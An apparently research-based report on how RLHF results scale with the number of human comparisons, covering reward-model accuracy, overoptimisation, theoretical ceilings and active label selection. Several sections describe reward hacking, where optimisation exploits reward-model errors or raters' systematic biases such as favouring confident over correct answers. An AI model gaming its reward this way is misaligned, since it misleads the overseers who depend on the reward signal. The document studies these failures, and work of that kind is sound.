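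Stiennon and colleagues trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on all their comparisons, a fairly small amount of data, and it began to approach the accuracy of a single person. On summaries of news articles, which were not in its training data, the model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%).

Some of this disagreement is label noise, random error that more labels can average out. Taking the majority choice of three raters raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, and 73% of the time on a sample they had not. Careful judging can therefore raise the ceiling, but it takes more human time per comparison.

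The accuracy ceiling also depends on which pairs are in the test. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues reported accuracy separately for pairs that raters had marked as clear-cut or close. The helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs where the rater called one answer significantly better. Where the rater saw a negligible difference or was unsure, it was right on 54.7%, barely better than guessing. Its average of 63.2% depended heavily on how many close pairs the test contained. Meta cared most about accuracy on the clear-cut pairs because they matter most for improving the chatbot.

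The two replies in a comparison also tend to get closer in quality as chatbots improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both replies had high scores. If a developer keeps adding comparisons from better chatbots to its test, accuracy could stay flat even as the reward model improves.

### When the test hides the progress

Random errors do more damage in test labels than in training labels. When Shen and colleagues deliberately reversed some of their training labels, accuracy stayed fairly high until 30–40% were reversed. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The errors mostly made the models less confident, moving their predictions towards 50% without changing which answer they scored higher.

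Errors in the test labels make a reward model's improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose its true accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but 30% of the test labels are wrong. The test counts the model as right whenever it agrees with the label, including when both are wrong, so its measured accuracy rises only from 62% to 66%. On a small test, random variation between samples could hide that four-point gain.

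More data may also fail to help because it is the wrong data for the test. Shen and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety. For most datasets and tasks, adding comparisons did not improve the results, and sometimes it made them worse. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from Bai and colleagues' dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly reports that a reward model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets did worse than one trained on a curated mixture.

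Few studies use real human labels to measure how a reward model improves over a wide range of dataset sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covers 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but all its labels came from a large reward model used in place of human raters.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used human labels in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* to test whether a reward model could learn more from the comparisons it already had, though they did not fit a scaling curve. They trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on 155,577 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They then tested it on pairs of science, mathematics and coding answers labelled by qualified annotators or by checks of the correct answer. Its loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by giving both answers even odds.

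The researchers then weighted each vote to set how strongly it influenced training. They chose the weights by calculating how a small change in each one would affect the finished model's loss on 6,796 other technical pairs. Without any new votes, this reduced the loss on held-out pairs to 0.557 and raised the typical probability the model gave to the better answer from about 52% to 57%.

The method needed those 6,796 technical pairs, which cost more per label than public votes, but a developer may not need many of them. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues started with 33,000 Arena votes and tried different ways of using a fixed number of technical pairs. For every number they tested, it worked best to set aside just 250 pairs for choosing the weights and train on the rest.

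## How much better does behaviour get with more comparisons?

An AI trained with RLHF behaves better when its reward model has learned from more comparisons, but each additional comparison helps less. The most precise estimate, from September 2026, is that the gain grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that formula, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

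### Training seeks out the reward model's mistakes

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs of outputs. RLHF is a harder test because it reinforces any output that gets a high score, even when the score is wrong.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, but the reward model scores it far above any good answer. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so these errors barely affect the reward model's accuracy. But if a developer generates 1,000 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that the developer keeps one of these bad answers. This procedure, known as best-of-n sampling, is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. Reinforcement learning also favours high-scoring outputs, but it changes the AI itself.

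Overoptimisation means pushing a reward model's score so high that the true quality of the output levels off or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this in 2020. They optimised several summarisers for a reward model's score, some more strongly than others, then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

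Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training can be extremely slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the AI is likely to produce. Training then barely favours one answer over another, and a less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can produce faster improvement.

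Full training runs also show a loose link between accuracy and behaviour. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained AIs with reward models that had scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on its benchmark, and the AIs were all about equally good. A developer could therefore pay for more comparisons, gain several points of accuracy and see no change in behaviour. Results were much worse when the reward model and the AI came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) looked for cheap tests that predict how much people will like the trained AI, because a full training run for every reward model costs too much.

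### The rise and fall of true reward

To study overoptimisation, researchers measure how far training has moved an AI from its starting behaviour, usually with KL divergence. For each output the trained AI produces, they divide its probability under the trained AI by its probability under the original one, take the natural logarithm, and average the results. If training made every typical output ten times as likely as before, the divergence would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A divergence budget is a limit on this number. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 nats for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

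Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a simulated rater, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against these smaller models and checked the results with the simulated rater, whose score counted as the true reward.

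The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true reward:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon errors overtake it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence to reach the same true reward, so a divergence limit that suits one method does not suit the other.

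One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado. The small reward model scored it much higher than the sponge, but the simulated rater scored it much lower. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the simulated rater scored it slightly above the sponge. So the simulated rater also made mistakes, even though the experiment treated its scores as the truth.

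Gao and colleagues attributed the curve to different kinds of error. Random error in the scores slows the gain in quality but never reverses it. If the error varies as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, only half of any rise in the score is real improvement. They thought the eventual fall came mostly from outputs unlike any in the training data. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better.

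Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but only once there were more than about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same true reward as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 did much better. They found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size.

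Some newer methods train the AI directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

Developers can delay the fall by collecting new comparisons on the AI's latest outputs, as Meta did every week for Llama 2. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using small models and a simulated rater. They ran four rounds and collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each. Even when they trained the reward model on only the newest batch, the AI did better after the final round than after the first, because the newer comparisons covered outputs that it now produced. Pooling all the batches worked best, but most methods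 gained less after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

The missing formula for dataset size came four years after Gao's experiments. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias treat RLHF as a problem of choosing a good answer from a large pool. The quality of each answer is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer in the pool suitable with probability p. The AI has learned from M comparisons and has a divergence budget of K. Its gain is the average quality of the answers it chooses, minus the average quality of the pool. Aouad and colleagues prove that

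gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from the data takes five steps to prove:

1. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers. Since the answers are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any others, and choosing one of those gives only average quality.
2. The AI therefore cannot beat an imaginary chooser who knows the exact quality of every compared answer and picks the best suitable one. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are suitable.
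3. Let Z be the amount by which that best answer exceeds the average, or zero if none does. For any positive number t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × excess) over all the suitable answers, because the best answer is one of them. With Gaussian quality, each term in the sum averages e^(t²σ²/2). The average of e^(tZ) is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2).
4. By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of tZ cannot exceed the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of Z is at most ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.
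5. This holds for every positive t, including the one that makes the expression smallest, t = √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))/σ. Substituting it gives σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The limit from the divergence budget has a similar proof. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity f under the trained AI is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the original AI. Here f is t times the excess quality of the chosen answer, for any positive t. The original AI chooses without knowing quality, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. The gain is therefore at most K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimise this bound gives σ × √(2K). Both limits apply, so the gain can't exceed the lower one.

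The proof doesn't depend on the labels' content, so the ceiling holds whether the labels are perfect or noisy, and for any method of training on them.

Aouad and colleagues also show that an AI can get fairly close to this ceiling. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair once among about √(2M) answers, and the AI then chooses the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. A million comparisons are enough to rank 1,414 answers this way. With large datasets and budgets, the gain is at least about 71% (1/√2) of the ceiling.

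### From a thousand comparisons to a trillion

If every answer suits every prompt (p = 1) and the divergence budget is large enough not to matter, the ceiling with 1,000 comparisons is √(2 ln 2,001), or about 3.9 standard deviations above the average answer. With 1,000,000 comparisons it is about 5.4, so a thousand times the data raises the ceiling by 38%.

Each doubling also adds less than the one before. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 adds 0.17 standard deviations, and going from one million to two million adds 0.13. Gains therefore slow more sharply than under the logarithmic law for accuracy, where every doubling adds the same amount.

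If the gain follows √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, doubling it requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to its fourth power. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, that would take a trillion. At four seconds per comparison and $20 an hour, the cost would rise from about $22 to about $22 billion.

The returns look better when measured by how rare the answers are. Only about one answer in 20,000 is at least 3.9 standard deviations above the average, compared with one in 28 million at 5.4. Whether the improvement is worth a thousand times the data depends on how much people value the rarer answer. They might notice the difference in a medical diagnosis but not in a chatbot's small talk.

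The formula also suggests that the optimisation budget K should grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation without raising the ceiling. In the example, K would be about 7.6 nats for 1,000 comparisons and 14.5 for a million.

### Testing the formula with a simulated rater

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth in a larger version of Gao's experiment. Their simulated rater had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, they generated 600 answers and split them into 300 pairs. They increased the dataset from 600 comparisons to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each.

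They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they tried best-of-n with values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average true reward reached before overoptimisation lowered it. They also tried a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely without discarding the rest.

They compared formulas by fitting each with two adjustable constants. The table shows R², the share of the variation each formula accounts for, in four of their ten settings.

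| Reward model and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact labels, reinforcement-learning stand-in | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger reward models but could not distinguish between the two formulas for the smallest one. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest model slightly better.

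The choice between √(log M) and log M, where M is the number of comparisons, matters mainly for forecasts to much larger datasets. If both curves pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a further thousandfold increase in data would add 85% of the gain between those points under √(log M), and 111% under log M. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a million comparisons under log M and a trillion under √(log M). The fitted curves also include a constant, so measured gains may not follow either rule exactly.

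To make the noisy labels, the researchers drew each choice at random using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model. This reversed 33.6% of the labels. The gain still grew in roughly the same way, though the fit was a little worse. They suspect more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

The experiment supports the shape of the curve better than it supports the explanation. Best-of-8,192 uses about 8 nats of divergence. If p were 1, the ceiling would stop rising at about 1,500 comparisons, because beyond that point the divergence budget would be the lower limit. But the measured gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. p could be very small, since the data would set the ceiling over this whole range if p were below 0.5%. Alternatively, the reward models could still have been well short of the ceiling.

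In the theory, comparisons contain no information about answers outside the dataset, so an AI choosing among entirely new answers would gain nothing from them. The reward models still helped in the test, where all the answers were new, because they generalised. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for how well comparisons carry over between prompts, but they did not measure it.

### Diminishing returns in full training runs

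Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected answers from a fixed AI rather than training one with reinforcement learning. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, had already used reinforcement learning to train models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, which they tested mostly on mathematics, science and programming. Performance improved quickly at first and then levelled off, even though the researchers had more than 200,000 prompts and the reward model's score kept rising.

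This plateau is evidence more about optimisation than about human feedback, because the reward model was fixed and the extra prompts needed no human labels. Adding those prompts resembles raising K while M stays the same, where the formula also predicts that gains will stop.

When Hou and colleagues gave the reward model more data instead, it kept getting better at picking correct solutions to mathematics problems. For the same amount of data, adding new questions helped more than adding solutions to existing ones. Aouad's dataset also grew by adding prompts, so its curve may overstate how much a developer would gain from collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

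Larger AIs gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter AI to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues saw the same tendency in 2022. A stronger AI starts with better answers, so a given reward model improves them less.

### Where the formula may fail

The formula assumes that quality follows a Gaussian distribution, which makes exceptionally good answers very rare. If they were more common, gains could grow faster. With an exponential distribution, for instance, the best of many draws improves in proportion to the logarithm of the number of draws, rather than the square root of that logarithm. Aouad and colleagues plotted the true rewards for four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the bad side, which would make gains grow more slowly, if anything.

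Errors in the reward model can also have long tails, meaning that a few outputs get enormous undeserved scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a divergence budget may then offer no protection. An AI can raise its average score without limit by producing those outputs very occasionally, while its behaviour hardly moves from the starting point and its true quality does not improve. The two reward models they examined mostly showed no sign of such tails, but they warn that future ones might. Aouad's formula is a ceiling, so it still holds, but the actual gain could be zero.

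Aouad's experiment used no human judges, and its noisy labels contained only random errors. If human raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, more comparisons will teach the reward model that preference more precisely. The curve would keep rising when measured by the raters' choices, but the answers would not become more correct.

The experiment also covered only single answers to single prompts, so it does not show how the curve changes for a task with hundreds of steps. The theory assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing their quality, so it excludes active selection, where developers choose the pairs they expect to be most informative.

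### Optimisation without a limit

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar model to study an AI with no divergence budget. The AI understands its environment and carries out whichever plan scores highest on an imperfect reward function. The researchers prove a minimum for how much information about people's preferences the reward function must contain to be safe. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the function has to cover. The function has to cover many because the AI will be unable to bring about most of them in the situation it faces.

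Their example is an AI that maintains an energy grid's software. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the reward function might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. At one bit per comparison, a single terabyte would take 8 trillion comparisons, or about $178 billion at the rates used above, so no developer could pay for millions of terabytes.

Much less information is enough when optimisation is weaker. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a tiny amount of information about people's preferences can improve results if a penalty for diverging keeps the AI close enough to its starting behaviour. This matches the early part of Gao's curve, where true reward rises before it falls.

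The enormous estimate for unlimited optimisation depends on the AI generalising very little. In the basic version of the proof, learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other blackout. A second version groups similar outcomes but still treats the groups as unrelated. Real preferences are more regular. A rule such as "keep the hospitals supplied with power" covers a vast number of outcomes, and pre-training text contains many such rules. That text also gives the model information about what people want, without developers having to pay raters for it.

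## Can the same behaviour be learned from far fewer judgments?

An AI can learn the same behaviour from far fewer judgments when the rater is simulated. The largest measured saving is about tenfold, from a Google DeepMind experiment in which an AI learned continuously and requested judgments only on the pairs of answers that would teach it most. The researchers project that the saving would grow to a thousandfold with more data. No published experiment appears to have measured such a saving with human raters.

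### Learning as the labels arrive

In offline RLHF, the simplest version, developers collect every comparison on answers from the starting model, even though the AI will produce better answers once training begins. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a method that updates both the reward model and the AI after every 64 comparisons.

The researchers started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model and used 200,000 training prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. The simulated rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It made each choice at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model.

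Each round has four steps:

1. The current AI writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the algorithm picks two of the 16 answers and asks the rater which is better.
3. The reward model learns from the 64 choices.
4. The AI learns from the updated reward model, using these prompts and 64 more that the rater never sees. The next round starts with the improved AI.

In the last step, the training signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats another answer, minus one half. If the reward model gives answer A a 70% chance of beating answer B, A gets +0.2 and B gets −0.2. Earlier online methods improved for a while under this kind of training and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a nudge of 0.05, A would get +0.25 and B −0.15. This probably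 helps because making one answer less likely makes others more likely, including some that are worse, and the nudge partly offsets this effect. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the AI also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

The method needs more computing per label, because the AI writes 32 answers for every comparison the rater makes. It also needs labels promptly, because each round of labelling has to finish before the next begins, and collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 rounds. With 64 raters working in parallel, that would take about 52 hours if each judgment took ten minutes, and over a year if each took a full working day.

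### Asking about the least certain pair

Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. The algorithm chooses among them by estimating how much the reward model still has to learn about each one. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, which added less than 5% to its parameters. Each network combines a fixed random part with a part that learns from the rater's choices. Training brings the 100 predictions together on familiar kinds of pairs, but the predictions differ on unfamiliar pairs because the random parts still have a large effect there.

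The algorithm selects the pair of answers for which the 100 predicted probabilities vary most, which isn't necessarily the pair most likely to split raters. If all 100 networks give answer A a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero because every network predicts the same even split. If half the networks give A a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the variance is high, and the rater's choice is evidence about which half is right.

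In one example, the AI was asked whether a comment that about 20% of our water intake comes from foods such as lettuce and celery was positive or negative. The least informative pair among its 16 answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", because choosing between them shows which answer the rater thinks is correct.

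Christiano and colleagues, who introduced RLHF in its present form in 2017, also chose the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked less well than choosing at random. The method depends on good estimates of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of making these estimates and reports that their quality depends heavily on the model that developers start from. Most earlier researchers started from general pre-trained models and could have done better with one already tuned for scoring answers.

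### Tenfold measured, thousandfold projected

Asghari and colleagues had the trained AI and the starting model answer 1,000 new prompts, then measured the win rate, which is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the trained AI's answer. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

Some of this gain came from updating the AI during collection rather than from choosing better pairs. The online method did much better than offline RLHF even when it picked pairs at random. A version that retrained everything after each 25,600 labels, which resembles Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2, also did much better than offline RLHF. A developer who already collects labels in batches should therefore expect to save less than tenfold.

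If a tenfold saving carried over to people, the 20,000 hours of feedback for InstructGPT would shrink to 2,000, which would cost $40,000 at $20 an hour.

The thousandfold figure comes from extending fitted curves. For each method, Asghari and colleagues fitted

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where w is the win rate and n is the number of labels. The constant a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, where the AI is no better than the starting model. The constant b sets how quickly its losses shrink, since each doubling of the labels multiplies the share of comparisons it loses by 2^(−b). According to the two curves, a million labels with the new method would do as much as a billion collected offline.

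A billion labels is 5,000 times the 200,000 used in the offline experiment. The curve for the new method also extends at least five times beyond its data, because there were only 200,000 training prompts.

The forecast is very sensitive to b. The saving grows from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If b were 1.5 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about seventyfold, and if b were the same for both methods, the saving would stay at tenfold.

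The formula also assumes that the win rate can approach 100%. But some prompts have one short correct answer, and if the starting model already gives it, even a perfect AI can only tie, which counts as 50%. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, the win rate could not exceed 95%.

### How this fits with a logarithmic law

The square-root-logarithmic law assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing their quality, so these results don't necessarily conflict with it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* leaves adaptive collection to future work.

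Choosing each comparison after seeing the earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose every label is correct and a developer wants a complete ranking of a list of answers. If the developer chooses the pairs in advance, a million comparisons can rank only the 1,414 answers mentioned earlier. Every pair must be compared, because any two answers might be neighbours in the ranking and only a direct comparison can settle the order of neighbours. A developer who sees each result before choosing the next pair can use merge sort, a standard procedure that combines short ranked lists into longer ones. It ranks 60,000 answers with fewer than 900,000 comparisons. Choosing the pairs in advance would take 1.8 billion, about 2,000 times as many.

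The gain in quality is much smaller. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,414 answers is on average about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 60,000 is about 4.3 above it. When returns diminish this steeply, even a modest improvement in behaviour can take an enormous number of extra labels. The factor of 2,000 doesn't predict what would happen in RLHF, because an approximate ranking would often be good enough and would take far fewer comparisons. But it shows that a thousandfold reduction in labels is compatible with slow, logarithmic growth in quality.

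The shape of the curve also depends on whether improvement is measured by score or by win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an AI whose answers score g points higher than the starting model's loses a share 1/(1 + e^g) of comparisons, which is close to e^(−g) when g is large. If g grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, the share it loses shrinks roughly as a power of n, which is the shape that Asghari and colleagues fitted. If g grew only as the square root of the logarithm, losses would eventually shrink more slowly than the fitted curve, and the forecasts for both methods would be too optimistic.

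The new method also has no fixed divergence budget, so the ceiling set by such a budget does not apply. Its penalty keeps the AI close to a moving average of its recent versions instead of its starting behaviour, so the AI can keep moving away from where it began.

### How to avoid wasting comparisons

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on active selection achieved gains of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used as little as one-sixth of the labels to match or beat standard ways of choosing pairs. The researchers collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and had another AI judge one pair.

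Their best methods chose pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and did better than methods that chose the most uncertain pair. Asghari's method also uses large gaps, but at a later step. It has the rater judge uncertain pairs, then trains the AI on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted scores. The best pair to ask about may therefore depend on how developers use the rater's judgment.

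A common strategy, known as optimism, is for an algorithm to assume that an uncertain answer is good until the evidence shows otherwise. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that this strategy can waste almost all its comparisons because a comparison reveals only the gap between two answers.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a default worth 1 point and two alternatives worth 0 each. The algorithm scores the alternatives relative to the default. If its first comparison is between the two alternatives, the result gives no information about how either compares with the default. The algorithm's optimistic estimate still rates at least one alternative as much better than the default, so it draws its next two answers from the alternatives and compares them again. It almost never compares either with the default,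 which would correct the estimate.

Li and Yan prove that the algorithm has at least a 16% chance of staying far from the best behaviour for up to ½ × exp(r/β) rounds, where r is the largest possible reward and β is the weight on staying close to the starting behaviour. With r = 1 and β = 0.02, about the value that worked best for InstructGPT, this is more than 10²¹ comparisons.

Comparing every new answer with one from a fixed reference model can also fail, because if the reference model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins and the AI learns very little from the label. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current AI with one from the previous version, and measure uncertainty relative to the latest version. They prove that with this method, the total shortfall from the best behaviour over T comparisons grows roughly as T^((β+1)/(β+2)). When β is close to zero, the average shortfall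 per comparison falls roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons.

This proof covers a fixed list of answers with no prompts, where learning about one answer reveals nothing about the others. The bound also grows at least as fast as the square of the number of answers, and a language model can write too many different answers to count. The result is useful for choosing which pairs to compare, but it does not predict how many labels a real system needs.

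*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, a method that takes account of similarities between answers. DEPO represents each answer as 512 numbers taken from the language model's internal activity. It records how the two answers in each past comparison differed, and gives a bonus to pairs that differ in new ways. For instance, if most past pairs differed in length, a pair that differed in tone would get a larger bonus.

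The exploration method DEPO was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained for three rounds with a reward model as the rater. On new prompts of the same kind, DEPO reached a win rate of 74.1%. DPO, a standard method that trains directly on comparisons, reached 72.5%, and two other exploration methods reached 72.9% and 73.2%. DEPO's lead over DPO was about a quarter of DPO's gain in its third round, so the saving in labels was probably small. The lead was larger on programming, where running the code supplied the labels. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems, compared with 57.6% to 58.4% for the other methods.

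Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on DEPO's shortfall, which they say becomes tighter when past comparisons are diverse. Their assumptions seem to rule this out. They represent the difference between two answers as a vector of length at most 1 in d dimensions, so its average squared size in the least-covered direction is at most 1/d. Even at that maximum, their bound for diverse data is no smaller than their general bound, apart from logarithmic factors, so the case for DEPO depends on its experiments.

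### No test with live raters

The simulated rater in Asghari's experiment was easier to learn from than a group of people would be. It made its choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward model also uses, so all its errors were random. It also graded the final AI, so if the AI learned a systematic mistake in the rater's preferences, that counted as success. Asghari and colleagues chose a rater much larger than the AI because they expected its choices to be complex enough for the results to apply to people, but they did not test this.

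People differ in their judgments and make systematic errors. Active selection could make this worse if the pairs that are most informative in theory are also the hardest for people to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that raters differ in reliability and describes methods that choose which rater to ask as well as which pair to ask about.

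Researchers can also test active selection on comparisons that already have labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) does this with preference datasets. It also gives a guarantee on the number of labels needed, which depends on how hard the problem is. Such tests show whether an algorithm chooses well from a fixed collection, but not whether an AI improves faster when people judge its newest answers. Judging the newest answers accounts for part of the gain in Asghari's experiment.

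*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment with real raters, in which 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a language model to continue a text in a positive or descriptive style. For summaries, the researchers used 60,000 comparisons, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the original. The raters liked these summaries, but the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb. Another risk, then, is that a more efficient algorithm would learn such a rule from fewer labels, and a test with the same raters would show this as an improvement.

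### Preferences already in public text

Developers can also save labels by first training a reward model on preferences that people have already expressed for other reasons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained models on millions of preference pairs from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that other users had quickly reverted as suspected vandalism. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on much smaller datasets about summaries, everyday situations and ethics.

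With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra training clearly improved accuracy in models with more than about a billion parameters, but smaller models did not seem to benefit. With 5,000 pairs it still helped large models, though less. Wang and colleagues later saw the same pattern with their 15 million forum pairs.

Askell and colleagues also found that replacing the forum rankings with simple labels of good and bad raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 percentage points at 500 pairs and 2 points at 5,000. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns the forum's particular order of quality, then has to unlearn it when the new task requires a different order. So although public preferences can reduce the number of labels needed, some of those labels may go towards correcting what the model learned from the public data.

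In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on text with no votes or ratings. They split passages from mathematical web pages in two and trained the model to score the true continuation of each opening above continuations from other passages. A batch of 32 passages gives 992 comparisons. Splitting passages in the middle of sentences worked much better than splitting only between sentences. The researchers think this is because more of the wrong continuations then came from the same document as the true one, which made them harder to reject.

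When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 11 million tokens (words or pieces of words), its score on RewardBench 2 rose by up to 7.7 points overall, 16.1 on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, measured at the best points during training. Its overall score was 36.2, well below those of all the reward models that the benchmark's creators used to train AIs. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.0, but it started from a version of Qwen that developers had already trained to follow instructions.

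Fan and colleagues then used the larger reward model to train other AIs with reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on a mathematics test, close to the 41.9% and 43.9% it reached with two Skywork reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs. But the Llama model still reached 39.9% when the researchers used their reward model as it was before training on the web text, with a random scoring layer. Training on the web text therefore added only 2.1 points of the 15.2-point gain. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it added 0.9 points.

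The method is also limited as a source of values, because the actual continuation of a web page may be rude or false, and the reward model would still learn to prefer it. Fan and colleagues tested the method mainly on mathematics, where a fitting continuation is more likely to be correct. They see it as a way to make human feedback cheaper, not to replace it.

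## How much longer does one judgment take when the task is longer?

Fewer judgments can still take more time in total if each one takes longer. In the most detailed measurement, experts needed almost two hours to review work that takes a professional nearly seven, or about 27% of the time. If that share holds, the time per judgment grows in proportion to the length of the task, which is increasing about tenfold a year on current trends. Some long tasks are far quicker to check, though often because a computer can do the checking.

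### Reviewing a day's work

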